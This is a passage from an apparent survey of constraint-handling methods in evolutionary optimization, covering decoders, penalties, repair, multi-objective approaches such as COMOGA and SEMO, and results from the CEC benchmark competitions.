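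Michalewicz quotes a 1994 study by Whitley and colleagues, which found that Lamarckian search is often extremely fast. On some functions, however, it converged to a local optimum while Baldwinian search found the global one. According to Coello Coello, Liepins and colleagues never wrote repaired solutions back into the population, while Nakano always did.

In 1993 Orvosh and Davis reported that, on many combinatorial problems, a search with repair does best when 5% of the repaired candidates replace their originals. This compromise became known as the 5% rule. But Michalewicz later found in experiments that, on many such problems, a different percentage gave better results or the percentage made no significant difference. He concluded that the best rate seems to depend on the problem and may change during a run, so 5% is probably best treated as a first guess.

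### Decoders and their bias

Suppose each candidate is an order of the four items, and the decoder packs each item in turn if it fits. The order CABD gives the load AC, because neither B nor D fits after C and A. Every order gives a feasible load with no room for another item.

Of the 24 possible orders, 14 give BCD, five give AC and five give AD. BCD is favoured because A is heavy and fits only if it comes early. The crude search that rejects overweight sets gives exactly the same shares, because adding random items that fit to an empty knapsack is the same as packing in a random order. The bias does little harm here, since the chance that 50 random orders all miss AC is less than one in 100,000. In a large problem, however, the orders that lead to the best load may be so rare that no starting population contains one.

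Michalewicz describes a decoder with a different bias. It sorts the items by value per unit of weight and reads a bit string as a list of items to pack if they fit. With A sorted before C, four of the 16 strings give AC and only one gives BCD. This bias helps in our knapsack, but it would hurt if D were worth 25.

Palmer and Kershenbaum drew up conditions for a good code, which Michalewicz and Coello Coello both repeat:

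1. Every feasible solution has a code.
2. Every code gives a feasible solution.
3. All feasible solutions have the same number of codes.
4. Decoding is fast.
5. A small change in the code makes a small change in the solution.

The order decoder meets the second and fourth conditions but breaks the other three. Breaking the first is harmless, since a load with room for another item can't be the best one when every item has a positive value. The count shows that it breaks the third. It also breaks the fifth, because swapping A and B in CABD gives CBAD, which changes the load from AC to BCD. That is useful here, since a search on bit strings needs three flips to make the same move. But if small changes usually led to unrelated solutions, selecting good solutions would do little to help the search find better ones.

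### Random keys

When a solution is an ordering of items, standard crossover can repeat one item and lose another. Bean's random keys avoid this by storing a number for each item and sorting the items by those numbers. Any list of distinct numbers gives a valid order, so standard crossover and mutation work.

| Candidate | Keys for A, B, C, D | Order | Load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent 1 | 0.62, 0.85, 0.17, 0.40 | CDAB | BCD |
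| Parent 2 | 0.10, 0.90, 0.55, 0.30 | ADCB | AD |
| Child 1 | 0.62, 0.85, 0.55, 0.30 | DCAB | BCD |
| Child 2 | 0.10, 0.90, 0.17, 0.40 | ACDB | AC |

Cutting the parents' keys in the middle produces two children, the second of which is the optimum. For scheduling, the whole-number part of a key can identify the machine that does a job, while the fraction sets the job's place in that machine's queue. Coello Coello reports that the method did worse than ordinary permutations with specially designed operators on one problem, DNA fragment assembly.

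In the ordinal representation, an older encoding for round trips, a valid child can still inherit very little from its parents. Each number gives a position in the list of cities not yet visited. Standard crossover always produces a legal tour, but the numbers in the second half of the child refer to a different list of remaining cities. In Michalewicz's example with nine cities, the last five numbers of one parent stand for cities 9, 4, 6, 3 and 2, but in the child the same numbers stand for 9, 7, 8, 6 and 5.

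### Penalties and repair on larger knapsacks

Michalewicz and Arabas (1994), in *Genetic algorithms for the 0/1 knapsack problem*, studied knapsacks in which each item goes in whole or stays out, as in our example. He, Zhou and Yao (2008), in *A Comparison of GAs Penalizing Infeasible Solutions and Repairing Infeasible Solutions*, describe Michalewicz's comparison of penalties, repair and decoders, and repeated it without the decoders. They used three penalties, where $e$ is the excess weight and $\rho$ is the highest value per unit of weight of any item:

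$$\ln(1+\rho e), \qquad \rho e, \qquad (\rho e)^2.$$

In our knapsack example, $\rho$ is 10. The logarithmic penalty subtracts only 4.1 from ABCD's score, so ABCD wins easily with 135.9. The linear penalty is equivalent to a penalty weight of 10, the threshold at which AC only ties for first place. The squared penalty is so large that AB and ACD both drop to 0.

In Michalewicz's experiments, the penalties found no feasible load within 500 generations when the knapsack could hold only a few items, and greedy repair, which removes the items with the lowest value per unit of weight, did best. With a larger knapsack, the logarithmic penalty did best. He and colleagues doubted the second result on theoretical grounds and ran new tests with 100, 250 and 500 items. The small knapsack could hold twice the largest possible weight of one item, and the large one half the total weight. These are typical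 values for 500 items, averaged over ten runs without crossover:

| Method | Small knapsack | Large knapsack |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic penalty | nothing feasible | 1,491 |
| Linear penalty | 131 | 3,602 |
| Squared penalty | 157 | 3,533 |
| Repair, removing random items | 223 | 3,704 |
| Greedy repair | 491 | 5,082 |

Greedy repair was the best method on all 90 test problems without crossover and on 84 of them with crossover. The logarithmic penalty was never the best, which contradicts Michalewicz's result for large knapsacks.

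In the table, random repair beat the linear penalty by only 3% in the large knapsack, while greedy repair beat it by 41%. Most of the gain therefore came from using value-to-weight ratios to choose which items to remove, and a penalty method with a mutation that favors removing low-ratio items might have gained much of it too. Repair itself mattered more in the small knapsack, where the weight limit is 50 and a random starting load of half the items weighs about 3,250. In the small-knapsack results that He and colleagues print, none of the penalties found a feasible load when heavier items tended to be more valuable.

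Greedy repair can also make moves that mutation practically never makes. In an example from He and colleagues, the search has packed every item except one, but the best load is that one item alone. Once mutation adds it, greedy repair removes all the others in a single step. With a penalty instead of repair, one mutation would have to remove them all by chance.

Decoders did well in a different test by Mumford (2003), which used problems with two knapsacks and up to 750 items, with 30 runs of 5,000 generations for each experiment. Candidates stored as orders gave the best results and penalties did very poorly, although the choice of mutation and crossover operators was also vital. A more recent study, *Adaptive landscape-aware constraint handling with application to binary knapsack problems*, found that different techniques do best on different knapsack problems.

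### Mapping a cube onto the feasible region

For continuous variables, Koziel and Michalewicz proposed a decoder called a homomorphous mapping. The search moves freely inside a cube, and the decoder turns each point of the cube into a feasible solution:

1. Choose a feasible reference point, which stands for the center of the cube.
2. From the reference point, follow a line in the direction that corresponds to the candidate's direction from the center.
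3. Find where the line leaves the feasible region, by repeatedly halving the interval that contains the boundary.
4. If the candidate lies a certain fraction of the way from the center to the surface of the cube, place the solution the same fraction of the way to the boundary.

Suppose $x$ lies between 0 and 10 and is constrained to be at most 7, and the reference point is 2. The codes run from −1 to 1. Code 1 gives 7, code 0.5 gives 4.5 and code −1 gives 0.

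If the line leaves the feasible region and re-enters it, the decoder joins the feasible pieces end to end. Suppose the feasible values are 0 to 3 and 8 to 10, with the reference point at 0. Code 0.59 then gives 2.95 and code 0.61 gives 8.05. The search can cross the gap without visiting an infeasible point, but a small change in the code produces a large change in the solution, which breaks the fifth condition above.

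Coello Coello reports that, in its designers' experiments, the method gave much better results than any earlier constraint-handling technique. An earlier mapping by Kim and Husbands worked with at most four variables. The new one has no such limit, but it has an extra parameter that takes several runs to set. The halving also adds computation, because locating the boundary to within a thousandth of the line's length takes about ten constraint checks per candidate.

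### Operators that never leave the feasible region

Genocop is a system for problems with linear constraints that needs neither repair nor a decoder. It first uses each equality to eliminate a variable. If three amounts must add up to 10 and none may be negative, the third is $10 - x_1 - x_2$, and the search handles only the first two, with $x_1 + x_2 \le 10$. Janikow and Michalewicz report in *Handling Constraints in Genetic Algorithms* that Genocop beat traditional methods on the nonlinear transportation problem.

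To mutate a variable, Genocop works out which values the constraints allow while the other variables stay fixed. For the candidate (3, 4), $x_1$ may lie anywhere between 0 and 6, and mutation draws its new value from that range. One version picks an end of the range, which puts the candidate right on the boundary. Crossover takes a weighted average of two parents,

$$aX + (1-a)Y, \qquad 0 \le a \le 1.$$

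Halfway between (3, 4) and (8, 1) lies (5.5, 2.5), which is feasible too. This always works because linear constraints define a convex region.

These operators preserve feasibility but can't create it, so Genocop needs a feasible starting point. It samples the search space for one and prompts the user to supply one if sampling fails. Michalewicz found that the method performed surprisingly well on many test functions and needed no special parameters. Its main limitation is that it requires a convex feasible region, and nonlinear constraints can make the region nonconvex. Genocop II, by Michalewicz and Attia, therefore keeps the operators for linear constraints and handles the nonlinear ones with its annealed penalty.

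### Repair with continuous variables

Genocop III replaces that penalty with repair. It keeps one population of search points, which satisfy the linear constraints, and another of reference points, which satisfy all the constraints. To score an infeasible search point, it tries points on the line between that point and a reference point until it finds a feasible one. One version starts at the midpoint and halves the remaining distance to the reference point with each further try.

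The earlier example has a feasible peak of 10 at $x = 2$, an infeasible peak of 20 at $x = 9$ and a limit of 7. If the reference point is at 2, repair moves the candidate at 9 to 5.5, where the objective is −1. If the reference point is at 6.5, repair moves the candidate to about 6.8, where the objective is 6.9. A candidate at the infeasible peak never scores higher than the feasible peak, so the infeasible peak can't mislead the search. But the same candidate can receive quite different scores in different generations, which makes selection less reliable.

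In the first experiments, on ten test problems, Genocop III worked best when it replaced the original points with their repaired versions 15% of the time. Michalewicz called this rate "a clear winner" over higher and lower ones. Orvosh and Davis recommended 5% for combinatorial problems. The 15% figure comes from tests of a single system.

Another approach uses the slope of the constraint. Takahama and Sakai's mutation, described in the previous section, works on this principle. For one violated constraint $g(x) \le 0$, the shortest step that would remove the violation if $g$ were linear leads to

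$$x - \frac{g(x)}{\|\nabla g(x)\|^2}\,\nabla g(x).$$

The first stage of Genocop II's example ended at (−1.5, −1.5), where $x_1^2 + x_2^2$ exceeds its limit of 2 by 2.5. One such step leads to (−1.083, −1.083) and cuts the excess to 0.35, and a second leads to about (−1.003, −1.003) and cuts it to 0.013. The repair finds the boundary quickly, but the search still has to move along it to reach the optimum at (−0.816, −1.155). Estimating the slope takes about one extra evaluation of the constraint per variable, which takes a long time with a slow simulator. A later section explains how some reinforcement learning systems correct a policy's unsafe actions in a similar way.

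### When repair is as hard as the problem

All these methods depend on knowing how to reach a feasible solution. This is trivial for a knapsack, but in a timetable, moving a lecture out of an occupied room may leave its lecturer with two classes at the same hour, and fixing that may displace a third class. Michalewicz warns that for most scheduling and timetabling problems, repair may be as complex as solving the original problem. There is no standard way to design a repair procedure, and one written for one problem is of little use on another.

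Kowalczyk tried to prevent conflicts between variables by checking, whenever the algorithm sets one, which values remain possible for the others. Coello Coello notes that this checking can take more computation than the optimization, and that Kowalczyk showed results for only two problems. Coello Coello recommends repair when it takes little computation, but warns that in other cases it can bias the search strongly enough to harm it. A penalty needs only a measure of violation, so it can be used even when nobody knows how to construct a feasible solution.

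## Treating constraint violation as a separate objective

A search can also treat the objective and the constraint violation as two separate goals. It then needs neither a penalty weight nor a way to repair candidates. It compares candidates by Pareto dominance, as NSGA-II does. One candidate dominates another if it is no worse on either goal and better on at least one. The Pareto front consists of the candidates that no other candidate dominates.

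### The front of the knapsack

In the knapsack example, the two objectives are to maximize value and minimize excess weight. AC dominates every other feasible set because it has the highest value among them and none of them has excess weight. It doesn't dominate any overweight set, because they are all worth more. Among the overweight sets, higher value always comes with more excess weight, so none dominates another. The front therefore consists of AC and the five overweight sets, the same sets that each ranked first at some value of epsilon two sections earlier. AB and ACD have the same value and excess weight, so the six sets give only five distinct points, and only AC is feasible.

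ABD is on the front, although no linear penalty weight ranks it first. A search based on dominance can therefore keep useful intermediate solutions that a linear penalty would never rank first.

But the user only wants AC. Cai and Wang (2006), in *A Multiobjective Optimization-Based Evolutionary Algorithm for Constrained Optimization*, point out that such a front contains at most one feasible solution (not counting ties), because the better of two feasible candidates dominates the other. Algorithms for several objectives usually try to spread their population along the whole front, so here they would spend most of their effort on overweight sets.

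With continuous variables, the front can contain infinitely many infeasible points. In the earlier problem of minimizing $x$ subject to $x \ge 1$, suppose $x$ is also bounded below by 0. Every point from 0 to 1 is then on the front, because lowering $x$ improves the objective but increases the violation. Within this range, dominance does not favor points closer to 1, whereas a linear penalty with any weight above 1 does.

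### COMOGA

Richardson and colleagues suggested using two objectives in 1989 but reported difficulties with it. Surry and Radcliffe (1997), in *The COMOGA Method*, found a way to control how much attention the search pays to each goal:

1. Measure the violation of each constraint separately.
2. Rank each candidate by how many members of the population dominate it on these violations, ignoring the objective.
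3. Choose parents in tournaments. With probability $p_{\text{cost}}$ the better objective wins, and otherwise the better rank wins. The other number breaks ties.
4. Decide in the same way which candidates the children replace.
5. If the share of feasible candidates is below a target, multiply $p_{\text{cost}}$ by $1-\delta$, where $\delta$ is a small constant. If the share is above the target, multiply $1-p_{\text{cost}}$ by $1-\delta$.

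With $\delta = 0.1$, for example, a probability of 0.5 becomes 0.45 or 0.55. Stochastic ranking, published three years later, also selects at random between the objective and the violation, but with a fixed probability.

Step 2 avoids the need for a common scale. One of the two welded beams in an earlier section had 10% too much stress and the other bent 20% too far. Neither dominates the other, whatever the units, so COMOGA needs no rule for how much stress is as bad as an inch of deflection. However, dominance becomes rare as the number of constraints grows. If two candidates violate $m$ constraints by independent random amounts, the chance that one dominates the other is $2^{1-m}$, which is 1/2 for two constraints and 1/512 for ten. Surry and Radcliffe therefore recommend adding up violations that share a unit.

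Surry and Radcliffe tested COMOGA on a real gas network with 25 pipes and six possible diameters for each, which makes about $2.8 \times 10^{19}$ designs. A design had to maintain a minimum pressure at every node, and every pipe needed at least one upstream pipe that was no narrower. A penalty that grew during the run worked well with good settings, but there were six to choose, and small changes to them often led to runs that found no valid network. COMOGA found the same best network with a similar number of evaluations and took much less experimentation to set up. In the sample runs they plotted, the penalty method first drove the population into the feasible region and then lowered the cost, while COMOGA's population approached the best networks from both sides of the region's boundary.

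COMOGA was also the only method to find a feasible solution in every run on the five problems Michalewicz had used. On g10, the eight-variable problem with a misleading objective, its median was 7,557, about 7% above the optimum, compared with 8,206 for the best earlier method. On the ten-variable problem, COMOGA's median was within 1% of the optimum.

It did worse on g13, which has three equality constraints and an optimum of 0.054. Its median there was 0.205, compared with 0.064 for the best earlier method. The test allowed a violation of up to 0.001 on each equality, so the feasible region was a very thin layer. The final solution's quality depended heavily on where the population first entered that layer.

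### One group for each constraint, or one tournament for all

COMOGA borrows from Schaffer's vector evaluated genetic algorithm of 1985, which selects part of the population by each objective. In 2000 Coello Coello applied the same idea to single constraints. Coello Coello and Mezura Montes (2002), in *Constraint-handling in genetic algorithms through the use of dominance-based tournament selection*, describe how it works. One group of candidates competes on the objective, and each constraint has a group of its own, so the welded beam's five constraints would require six groups. In a constraint's group, a candidate's score depends on the first of these cases that applies:

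- If it violates that constraint, the score is the size of the violation.
- If it violates other constraints, the score is the number of them.
- If it is feasible, the score is its objective value.

The method gave good results on several problems but needed many evaluations. Cai and Wang add that it is unclear how large each group should be.

Coello Coello and Mezura Montes replaced the groups with tournaments. These follow Deb's feasibility rules except when both candidates are infeasible. In that case, the algorithm compares only the constraint violations of each candidate with those of a small sample of the population. If a member of the sample dominates one candidate but no member dominates the other, the undominated candidate wins. Otherwise, the candidate with the smaller total violation wins. To preserve diversity, one selection in a hundred is made at random between the two candidates.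 About half the population was still infeasible near the end of the runs.

On a ten-bar truss, 30 runs of 80,000 evaluations each produced designs with an average weight of 5,198 pounds. Even the worst run, at 5,275 pounds, was lighter than the best result from eight classical optimizers, 5,471 pounds.

The study's best design for the welded beam cost 1.728, far less than the 2.38 in earlier sections, but the problem was probably easier. Under the study's formula, an older design by Ragsdell and Phillips, which cost 2.386, has a shear stress of about 7,860 pounds per square inch, well below the limit of 13,600. Doubling the part of the stress that comes from twisting puts that design almost exactly at the limit, which suggests the older work used a stricter formula. Under the stricter formula, the 1.728 design would exceed the limit by 72%.

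### The search-bias critique

Any penalty biases the search, because its weight makes some infeasible candidates more attractive than others. Ranking candidates by dominance seemed to avoid the subjective choice of weight, but Runarsson and Yao questioned whether avoiding it was a good idea. *Evolutionary search and constraint violations* (2003) compared penalty and multi-objective methods on common benchmark problems and concluded that the multi-objective methods were neither efficient nor effective in practice. *Search biases in constrained evolutionary optimization* (2005) analyzed when the multi-objective approach should work and when it should fail, and again questioned its unbiased form.

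The one-variable example shows why a bias can be useful. An unbiased search treats all candidates between 0 and 1 as equally good, although the user prefers those closer to 1. COMOGA's target for feasible candidates introduces a bias, as does Coello Coello and Mezura Montes's tournament rule that a feasible candidate always beats an infeasible one.

Cai and Wang's method shows how much such a bias can matter. In each generation, crossover produces ten children. The algorithm finds the children that no other child dominates, and one of them may replace a member of the population that it dominates. This step alone does not favor feasible solutions, so Cai and Wang added an archive. Whenever all ten children are infeasible, the algorithm archives the one with the smallest violation. At regular intervals, archived candidates replace random members of the population.

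They made 50 runs of 350,000 evaluations on each of the 13 functions that Runarsson and Yao had used for stochastic ranking. Every run found the optimum on 12 of the functions, and 48 of the 50 runs found it on g02. Without the archive, the algorithm found no feasible solution on six functions, and on three others it found feasible solutions but missed the optimum. This agrees with Runarsson and Yao's critique, because the children often failed to dominate any member of the population, and the population then stopped moving towards the feasible region.

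The same rule can exclude even the best solution. Suppose a knapsack population consists of ABC, ABD and ABCD, and crossover produces AC. AC has a lower value than all three, so it dominates none of them and can't replace any. Cai and Wang observed this on g13, where feasible children appeared and then disappeared. They fixed this by switching to the feasibility rules when the whole population is infeasible and its violations are nearly equal.

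The method has no penalty weight, but Cai and Wang tuned a crossover setting separately for each function by trying several values, and the chosen values ranged from 3 to 11. Stochastic ranking had used one setting for all functions, so the comparison favors the newer method. Mezura-Montes and Coello Coello had compared four multi-objective methods and found that such methods need additional mechanisms to work well.

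### When a second objective provably helps

The strongest evidence for using a second objective comes from runtime theory. Much of it concerns a simple algorithm called SEMO, which keeps one candidate for each non-dominated pair of objective values found so far. At each step, SEMO picks a candidate at random and flips one random bit. If no existing member dominates the result, SEMO keeps it and removes any members it dominates. A variant, GSEMO, flips each bit independently with a small probability.

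SEMO always finds AC in the knapsack if it runs long enough. Adding an item to the most valuable member gives a set that no member dominates, so ABCD eventually joins the population. Dropping D from ABCD gives ABC, and then dropping B gives AC. All three sets are on the front, so SEMO never discards them. The crude single-change search often got stuck at other sets. But SEMO is slower, because once the population has five members, it picks ABC only one time in five.

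The two 100-bit examples from the earlier section on runtime theory show the same trade. These are the approximate average numbers of attempts, with GSEMO in the last column:

| Problem | Suitable penalty | Unsuitable penalty | Violation as an objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| String with 98 and 99 ones forbidden, starting at 97 | under 500 | 2.65 million | 900 |
| Knapsack with 100 equal items, starting overfull | a few hundred | $10^{71}$ | at most 9,500 |

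Using violation as an objective takes longer than a well-chosen penalty, but it removes the risk of choosing a disastrous one.

Neumann and Wegener (2006), in *Minimum spanning trees made easier via multi-objective optimization*, proved that treating constraint violation as a separate objective helps on a textbook problem. The task is to connect all $n$ nodes of a network with the lightest subset of its $m$ weighted links. They had earlier analyzed an approach that penalized disconnected sets of links. On some dense networks, its expected time grows in proportion to $m^2 \log n$. Removing a link from a tree disconnects it, and adding one makes it heavier, so any improvement has to add one link and remove another in the same step. A particular swap takes about $m^2$ attempts.

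The two-objective version minimizes the number of separate parts and the total weight. Suppose three nodes have links of weight 1, 2 and 3 between them, and the current tree uses the links of weight 2 and 3. SEMO can reach the lightest tree by changing one link at a time. It can first drop the link of weight 3 and keep the result, because it weighs less even though it has one more part. It can then add the link of weight 1.

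The proof extends this to any network:

1. The front has exactly $n$ members, the lightest set of links for each number of parts from 1 to $n$.
2. The empty set of links is one of them, and SEMO finds it fairly quickly.
3. Adding the lightest link that joins two parts turns the best solution with $i$ parts into the best one with $i-1$.
4. SEMO picks the right member with a probability of at least $1/n$ and the right link with a probability of $1/m$, so each such step takes at most $nm$ attempts on average.
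5. After $n-1$ steps the network is connected, which gives a total of at most about $mn^2$.

On dense networks, $m$ is roughly proportional to $n^2$, so the bounds are $n^4$ for two objectives and $n^4 \log n$ for one, a proven gain of only a logarithmic factor. On sparse networks, where $m$ is roughly proportional to $n$, the bound for two objectives is $n^3$, which is worse than the bound of $n^2 \log n$ for one.

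Experiments confirmed the difference. On complete networks with 32 nodes and random weights, each of SEMO's 100 runs was faster than every run of the corresponding single-objective search. On sparse networks with 100 nodes, the single-objective search was much faster. Neumann and Wegener stress that nobody should expect either method to beat the standard algorithms for this problem.

In this problem, the infeasible part of the front is useful because it is short and each member is one link away from the next, so the members form a path to the answer. In the one-variable example, the infeasible part of the front has infinitely many points, and nothing leads the search along it.

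Covering problems can offer a similar path. Suppose that a network links each of 10 hubs to each of 90 other nodes, and the task is to select as few nodes as possible so that every link has a selected end. The best selection is the 10 hubs. A search that puts feasibility first and has selected the 90 other nodes can leave that selection only by adding all 10 hubs and dropping at least 10 other nodes in one mutation, which takes about $4 \times 10^{27}$ attempts. If the number of uncovered links is a second objective, GSEMO can empty the selection and then add the hubs one at a time, which takes at most about 220,000 attempts on average.

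The same reasoning gives a guarantee when finding the exact optimum is hard. Suppose we want to cover $n$ elements with as few of $m$ given sets as possible, and the best cover uses $k$ sets. Because those $k$ sets cover everything, at least one of them covers at least $1/k$ of the elements still uncovered at any point. Starting from an empty selection, SEMO needs at most $(n+1)m$ attempts on average to pick the right member and add such a set. After about $k \ln n$ additions, every element is covered, so the result has at most about $\ln n$ times as many sets as the best cover. If we can choose only $k$ sets and want to cover as many elements as possible, $k$ additions cover at least 63% as many as the best $k$ sets would.

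A second objective can also speed up algorithms that aren't evolutionary. Neumann and Laumanns, in *Speeding Up Approximation Algorithms for NP-hard Spanning Forest Problems by Multi-objective Optimization*, studied minimum spanning trees with low maximum degree. An earlier algorithm by Fischer finds a minimum spanning tree with maximum degree at most $b\Delta^* + \lceil \log_b n \rceil$ in time $O(n^{4+1/\ln b})$, where $\Delta^*$ is the lowest possible maximum degree and $b$ is any constant above 1. Neumann and Laumanns's deterministic algorithm guarantees the same quality for spanning forests with every possible number of connected components and runs in time $O(n^{3+1/\ln b})$, a bound lower by a factor of $n$.

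## What comparisons and competitions have shown

People who propose a constraint-handling method usually choose the test problems themselves, so results from different papers are hard to compare. Michalewicz made this complaint in 1995 and responded by testing six methods on five problems with known solutions, using modified versions of one program.

### Six methods on five problems

Michalewicz ran each method ten times, with 5,000 generations per run and a population of 70. The table gives the median results and labels the problems with the names later studies gave them. Lower values are better for every problem. An asterisk marks a median solution that breaks at least one constraint by more than 0.001. A dash means that Michalewicz did not apply the method or got no meaningful result.

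| | g01 | g07 | g09 | g10 | g13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variables | 13 | 10 | 7 | 8 | 5 |
| Feasible share of search space | 0.0111% | 0.0003% | 0.5121% | 0.0010% | 0.0000% |
| Active constraints at the optimum | 6 of 9 | 6 of 8 | 2 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 3 |
| Optimum | −15.000 | 24.306 | 680.630 | 7,049 | 0.054 |
| Penalty with levels | −15.002* | 29.258* | 681.262* | 2,450* | 0.955 |
| Rising penalty | −15.000 | 26.905 | 681.111 | 4,213* | 0.812 |
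| Behavioral memory | −15.000 | – | 681.175 | 8,271 | – |
| Genocop II | −15.000 | 24.418* | 680.718 | 8,206 | 0.064 |
| Powell and Skolnick | −15.000 | 22.932* | 682.682 | 2,101* | 0.091 |
| Death penalty, feasible start | −14.999 | 27.116 | 681.826 | 8,559 | – |

Genocop II had the best feasible median on g09, g10 and g13, while the rising penalty had the best on g07. Michalewicz rated the death penalty poorly, but it returned feasible solutions on g10, where three of the other methods returned none.

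The starting population could matter as much as the method. On g07, Powell and Skolnick's method ended well outside the feasible region when it started from random candidates, but it gave the best results of any method when Michalewicz started it from feasible ones.

On g10, Michalewicz wrote that the reward for breaking constraints was "too large to resist". By his figures, the objective can fall to 2,100 at a point that breaks three constraints by about 0.16, 1.12 and 0.30. The penalty with levels multiplied squared violations by at most 1,000, which adds at most about 1,370 and leaves the infeasible point with less than half the score of the feasible optimum. The coefficient would have to exceed about 3,600 for the feasible optimum to score better. Michalewicz had chosen the levels arbitrarily and used the same ones on every problem, so the test is better evidence of how untuned penalties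 perform than of what this method can do at its best.

Michalewicz and Schoenauer reviewed the field in 1996 and again found that no method was best on every problem. Deb reports that they considered plain static penalties more robust than elaborate methods. The 1995 table gives this view little support, since the median solution from the penalty with levels was infeasible on four of the five problems. But that penalty is an elaborate form of static penalty, and its violations on g01 and g09 were small.

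### What makes a constrained problem hard

Michalewicz estimated the feasible shares in the table by drawing a million random points for each problem. No single property, including these shares, predicted how hard a problem would be. Both g07 and g10 have six active constraints, and g07 has the smaller feasible share, yet most methods came much closer to the optimum on g07. He suspected that the shape of the objective, together with the layout of the feasible region, mattered more.

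In *A Study of Mechanisms to Handle Constraints in Evolutionary Algorithms*, Mezura-Montes and Coello Coello tested one algorithm on new problems to look for sources of difficulty. The algorithm was an evolution strategy that followed the feasibility rules but let the best infeasible candidate survive about 3% of the time. On the 13 functions that Runarsson and Yao had used, it was competitive with stochastic ranking and needed 240,000 evaluations instead of 350,000. Its average result was better on g10 (7,253 against 7,559) but worse on g13 (0.166 against 0.057).

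Mezura-Montes and Coello Coello then added 11 problems, g14 to g24, and kept the settings unchanged. The algorithm found no feasible solution on g17, g20, g21, g22 or g23, the only added problems with four or more equality constraints. It found the optimum of g16 in every run, although that problem has 38 inequality constraints. They concluded that the main difficulties were having many variables and having many nonlinear equalities. Equalities seem able to cause failure even when there are few variables, because g17 has only six. On g19, which has 15 variables and no equalities, every reported result was feasible, but the median was 12% worse than the optimum.

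Both this algorithm and stochastic ranking solved g12 in every run, even though its feasible region consists of 729 separate spheres. However, g12 has only three variables, so a population can sample the space fairly densely.

These results come from a single algorithm, and other features may matter to others. In *Benchmarking evolutionary algorithms for single objective real-valued constrained optimization*, Hellwig and Beyer (2018) list more than a dozen ways constrained problems can differ, including the ruggedness of the objective and the orientation of the feasible region. They consider it an open question which of these make a problem hard, even for one class of algorithms.

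### From the g-functions to the competitions

The 13 older functions and the 11 additions became the test set for a competition at the 2006 IEEE Congress on Evolutionary Computation (CEC). *Problem Definitions and Evaluation Criteria for the CEC 2006 Special Session* (Liang, Runarsson and colleagues, 2006) set out the rules. Its co-authors included Deb, Mezura-Montes and Coello Coello, so several designers of leading methods helped to define the benchmark. Several algorithms could soon solve these problems well, so results on them no longer showed which algorithm was better. Most of the functions also have a fixed number of variables, so researchers could not make them harder by adding more.

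The 2010 competition therefore used 18 new problems, each with a 10-variable and a 30-variable version. Twelve of them have equality constraints, and on those 12 the feasible share of the search space is practically zero. Each entry had 25 runs per version, with 200,000 evaluations for 10 variables and 600,000 for 30. An equality counted as satisfied within a tolerance of 0.0001. Suganthan (2010), in *Comparison of Results on the 2010 CEC Benchmark Function Set*, gives the scoring rule:

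1. Rank the entries that found a feasible solution in every run by their mean result.
2. Rank those that did so in only some runs by the share of runs that succeeded.
3. Rank those that never did so by their constraint violation.
4. Average each entry's ranks over the 36 cases.

The rule ranks algorithms much as the feasibility rules rank candidate solutions. An algorithm that finds the optimum in 24 of 25 runs but no feasible solution in the other ranks behind one that finds feasible but poor solutions in all 25. This favors reliability over accuracy, which may not suit a user who can run the program again.

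Twelve algorithms took part, and the table shows seven of them. The descriptions from fourth place down come from Mezura-Montes and Coello Coello's 2011 survey.

| Place | Entry | Average rank | Search engine | Constraint handling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | εDEg | 2.75 | differential evolution | epsilon comparison |
| 2 | ECHT | 4.11 | differential evolution | four methods in parallel |
| 4 | DCDE | 4.97 | differential evolution | parts of the population work on different constraints |
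| 5 | Co-CLPSO | 5.11 | particle swarm | as DCDE |
| 8 | CDEb6e6rl | 7.11 | differential evolution | modified feasibility rules |
| 9 | RGA | 7.81 | genetic algorithm | feasibility rules with a gradient operator |
| 11 | MTS | 9.58 | multiple trajectory search | feasibility rules |

Takahama and Sakai's entry won, and the "g" in its name apparently stands for the gradient-based mutation they had used before. Mallipeddi and Suganthan, who had also written the problem definitions, came second. Their entry keeps four populations, one each for the feasibility rules, a self-adaptive penalty, the epsilon comparison and stochastic ranking. Offspring compete for places in all four, so a candidate that one method rejects may survive under another.

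Rankings varied a lot from problem to problem, which the averages don't show. εDEg came first or tied for first on 12 of the 18 problems with 10 variables. With 30 variables, it did so on only four, and it came tenth on one problem. Nine of the 12 entries came first or tied for first on at least one problem, including the entry that finished last overall. CDEb6e6rl came eleventh on problem C09 with 10 variables but first with 30. It came last on C10 with 30 variables. Both problems have a single equality constraint, but the constraint in C10 is rotated, so its variables no longer act independently.

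The 2018 competition reused the 2017 set of 28 problems. By then most of the effort seems to have gone into the underlying search algorithm. The competition's page, *Special Session & Competitions on Real-Parameter Single Objective Optimization (3 Different Cases)*, lists three papers on the constrained set (CAL-SHADE, LSHADE44 and LSHADE44+IDE), all built on the same family of differential evolution algorithms.

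UDE-II won in 2018, according to *UDE-III* (Trivedi and Chauhan, 2024), which presents its successor. They name six versions of differential evolution that inspired UDE-II. At least four of these (CoDE, JADE, SaDE and SHADE) are general-purpose algorithms with no constraint handling of their own. The original UDE handled constraints with a static penalty.

### Is it the constraint method or the search engine?

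A competition compares whole programs, so a win for εDEg cannot show that the epsilon comparison is better than stochastic ranking. Runarsson and Yao greatly improved their g10 results, described earlier, by changing only how fast the mutation lengths adapt, so anyone who had seen only the first runs might have wrongly blamed the constraint handling.

A fairer test keeps the engine fixed and changes only the constraint method. *Constraint Handling Techniques for Metaheuristics* did this with 12 methods on 20 problems, with 20 runs for each combination. The engine was the pity beetle algorithm, a population search modelled on the way bark beetles look for trees. Four of the methods were established ones, and counting which of these had the best feasible median on each problem gives the following:

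| Method | Problems with the best median |
|---|---|
| Feasibility rules | 7 |
| Adaptive penalty | 6 |
| Epsilon comparison | 4 |
| Stochastic ranking | 3 |

Many of the margins are small, so the leading methods are nearly tied. The other eight methods were new variants that also consider the number of violated constraints. The study reports that these variants did better overall, but its authors designed them and warn that the findings may not hold for other problems or another engine.

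Stochastic ranking did surprisingly badly in the beetle algorithm. On g10 its median was 12,484, about 77% above the optimum, and on five problems it did not converge to feasible solutions. In Runarsson and Yao's evolution strategy, the same method averaged 7,559 on g10. Part of the difference may come from the number of evaluations, which was 350,000 for the evolution strategy and apparently 80,000 for the beetle algorithm. The beetle algorithm also stores the best positions it has found. Because stochastic ranking depends partly on chance, an infeasible position might be ranked best and stay in memory, whereas the evolution strategy replaces its parents in every generation.

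On g09, the search algorithm made far more difference than the constraint method. The 12 medians ranged from 759 to 1,400, while the optimum is 681. In 1995, all six of Michalewicz's methods had medians below 683, and even the death penalty reached 682. Constraint handling does not easily explain the gap, though his runs were probably longer.

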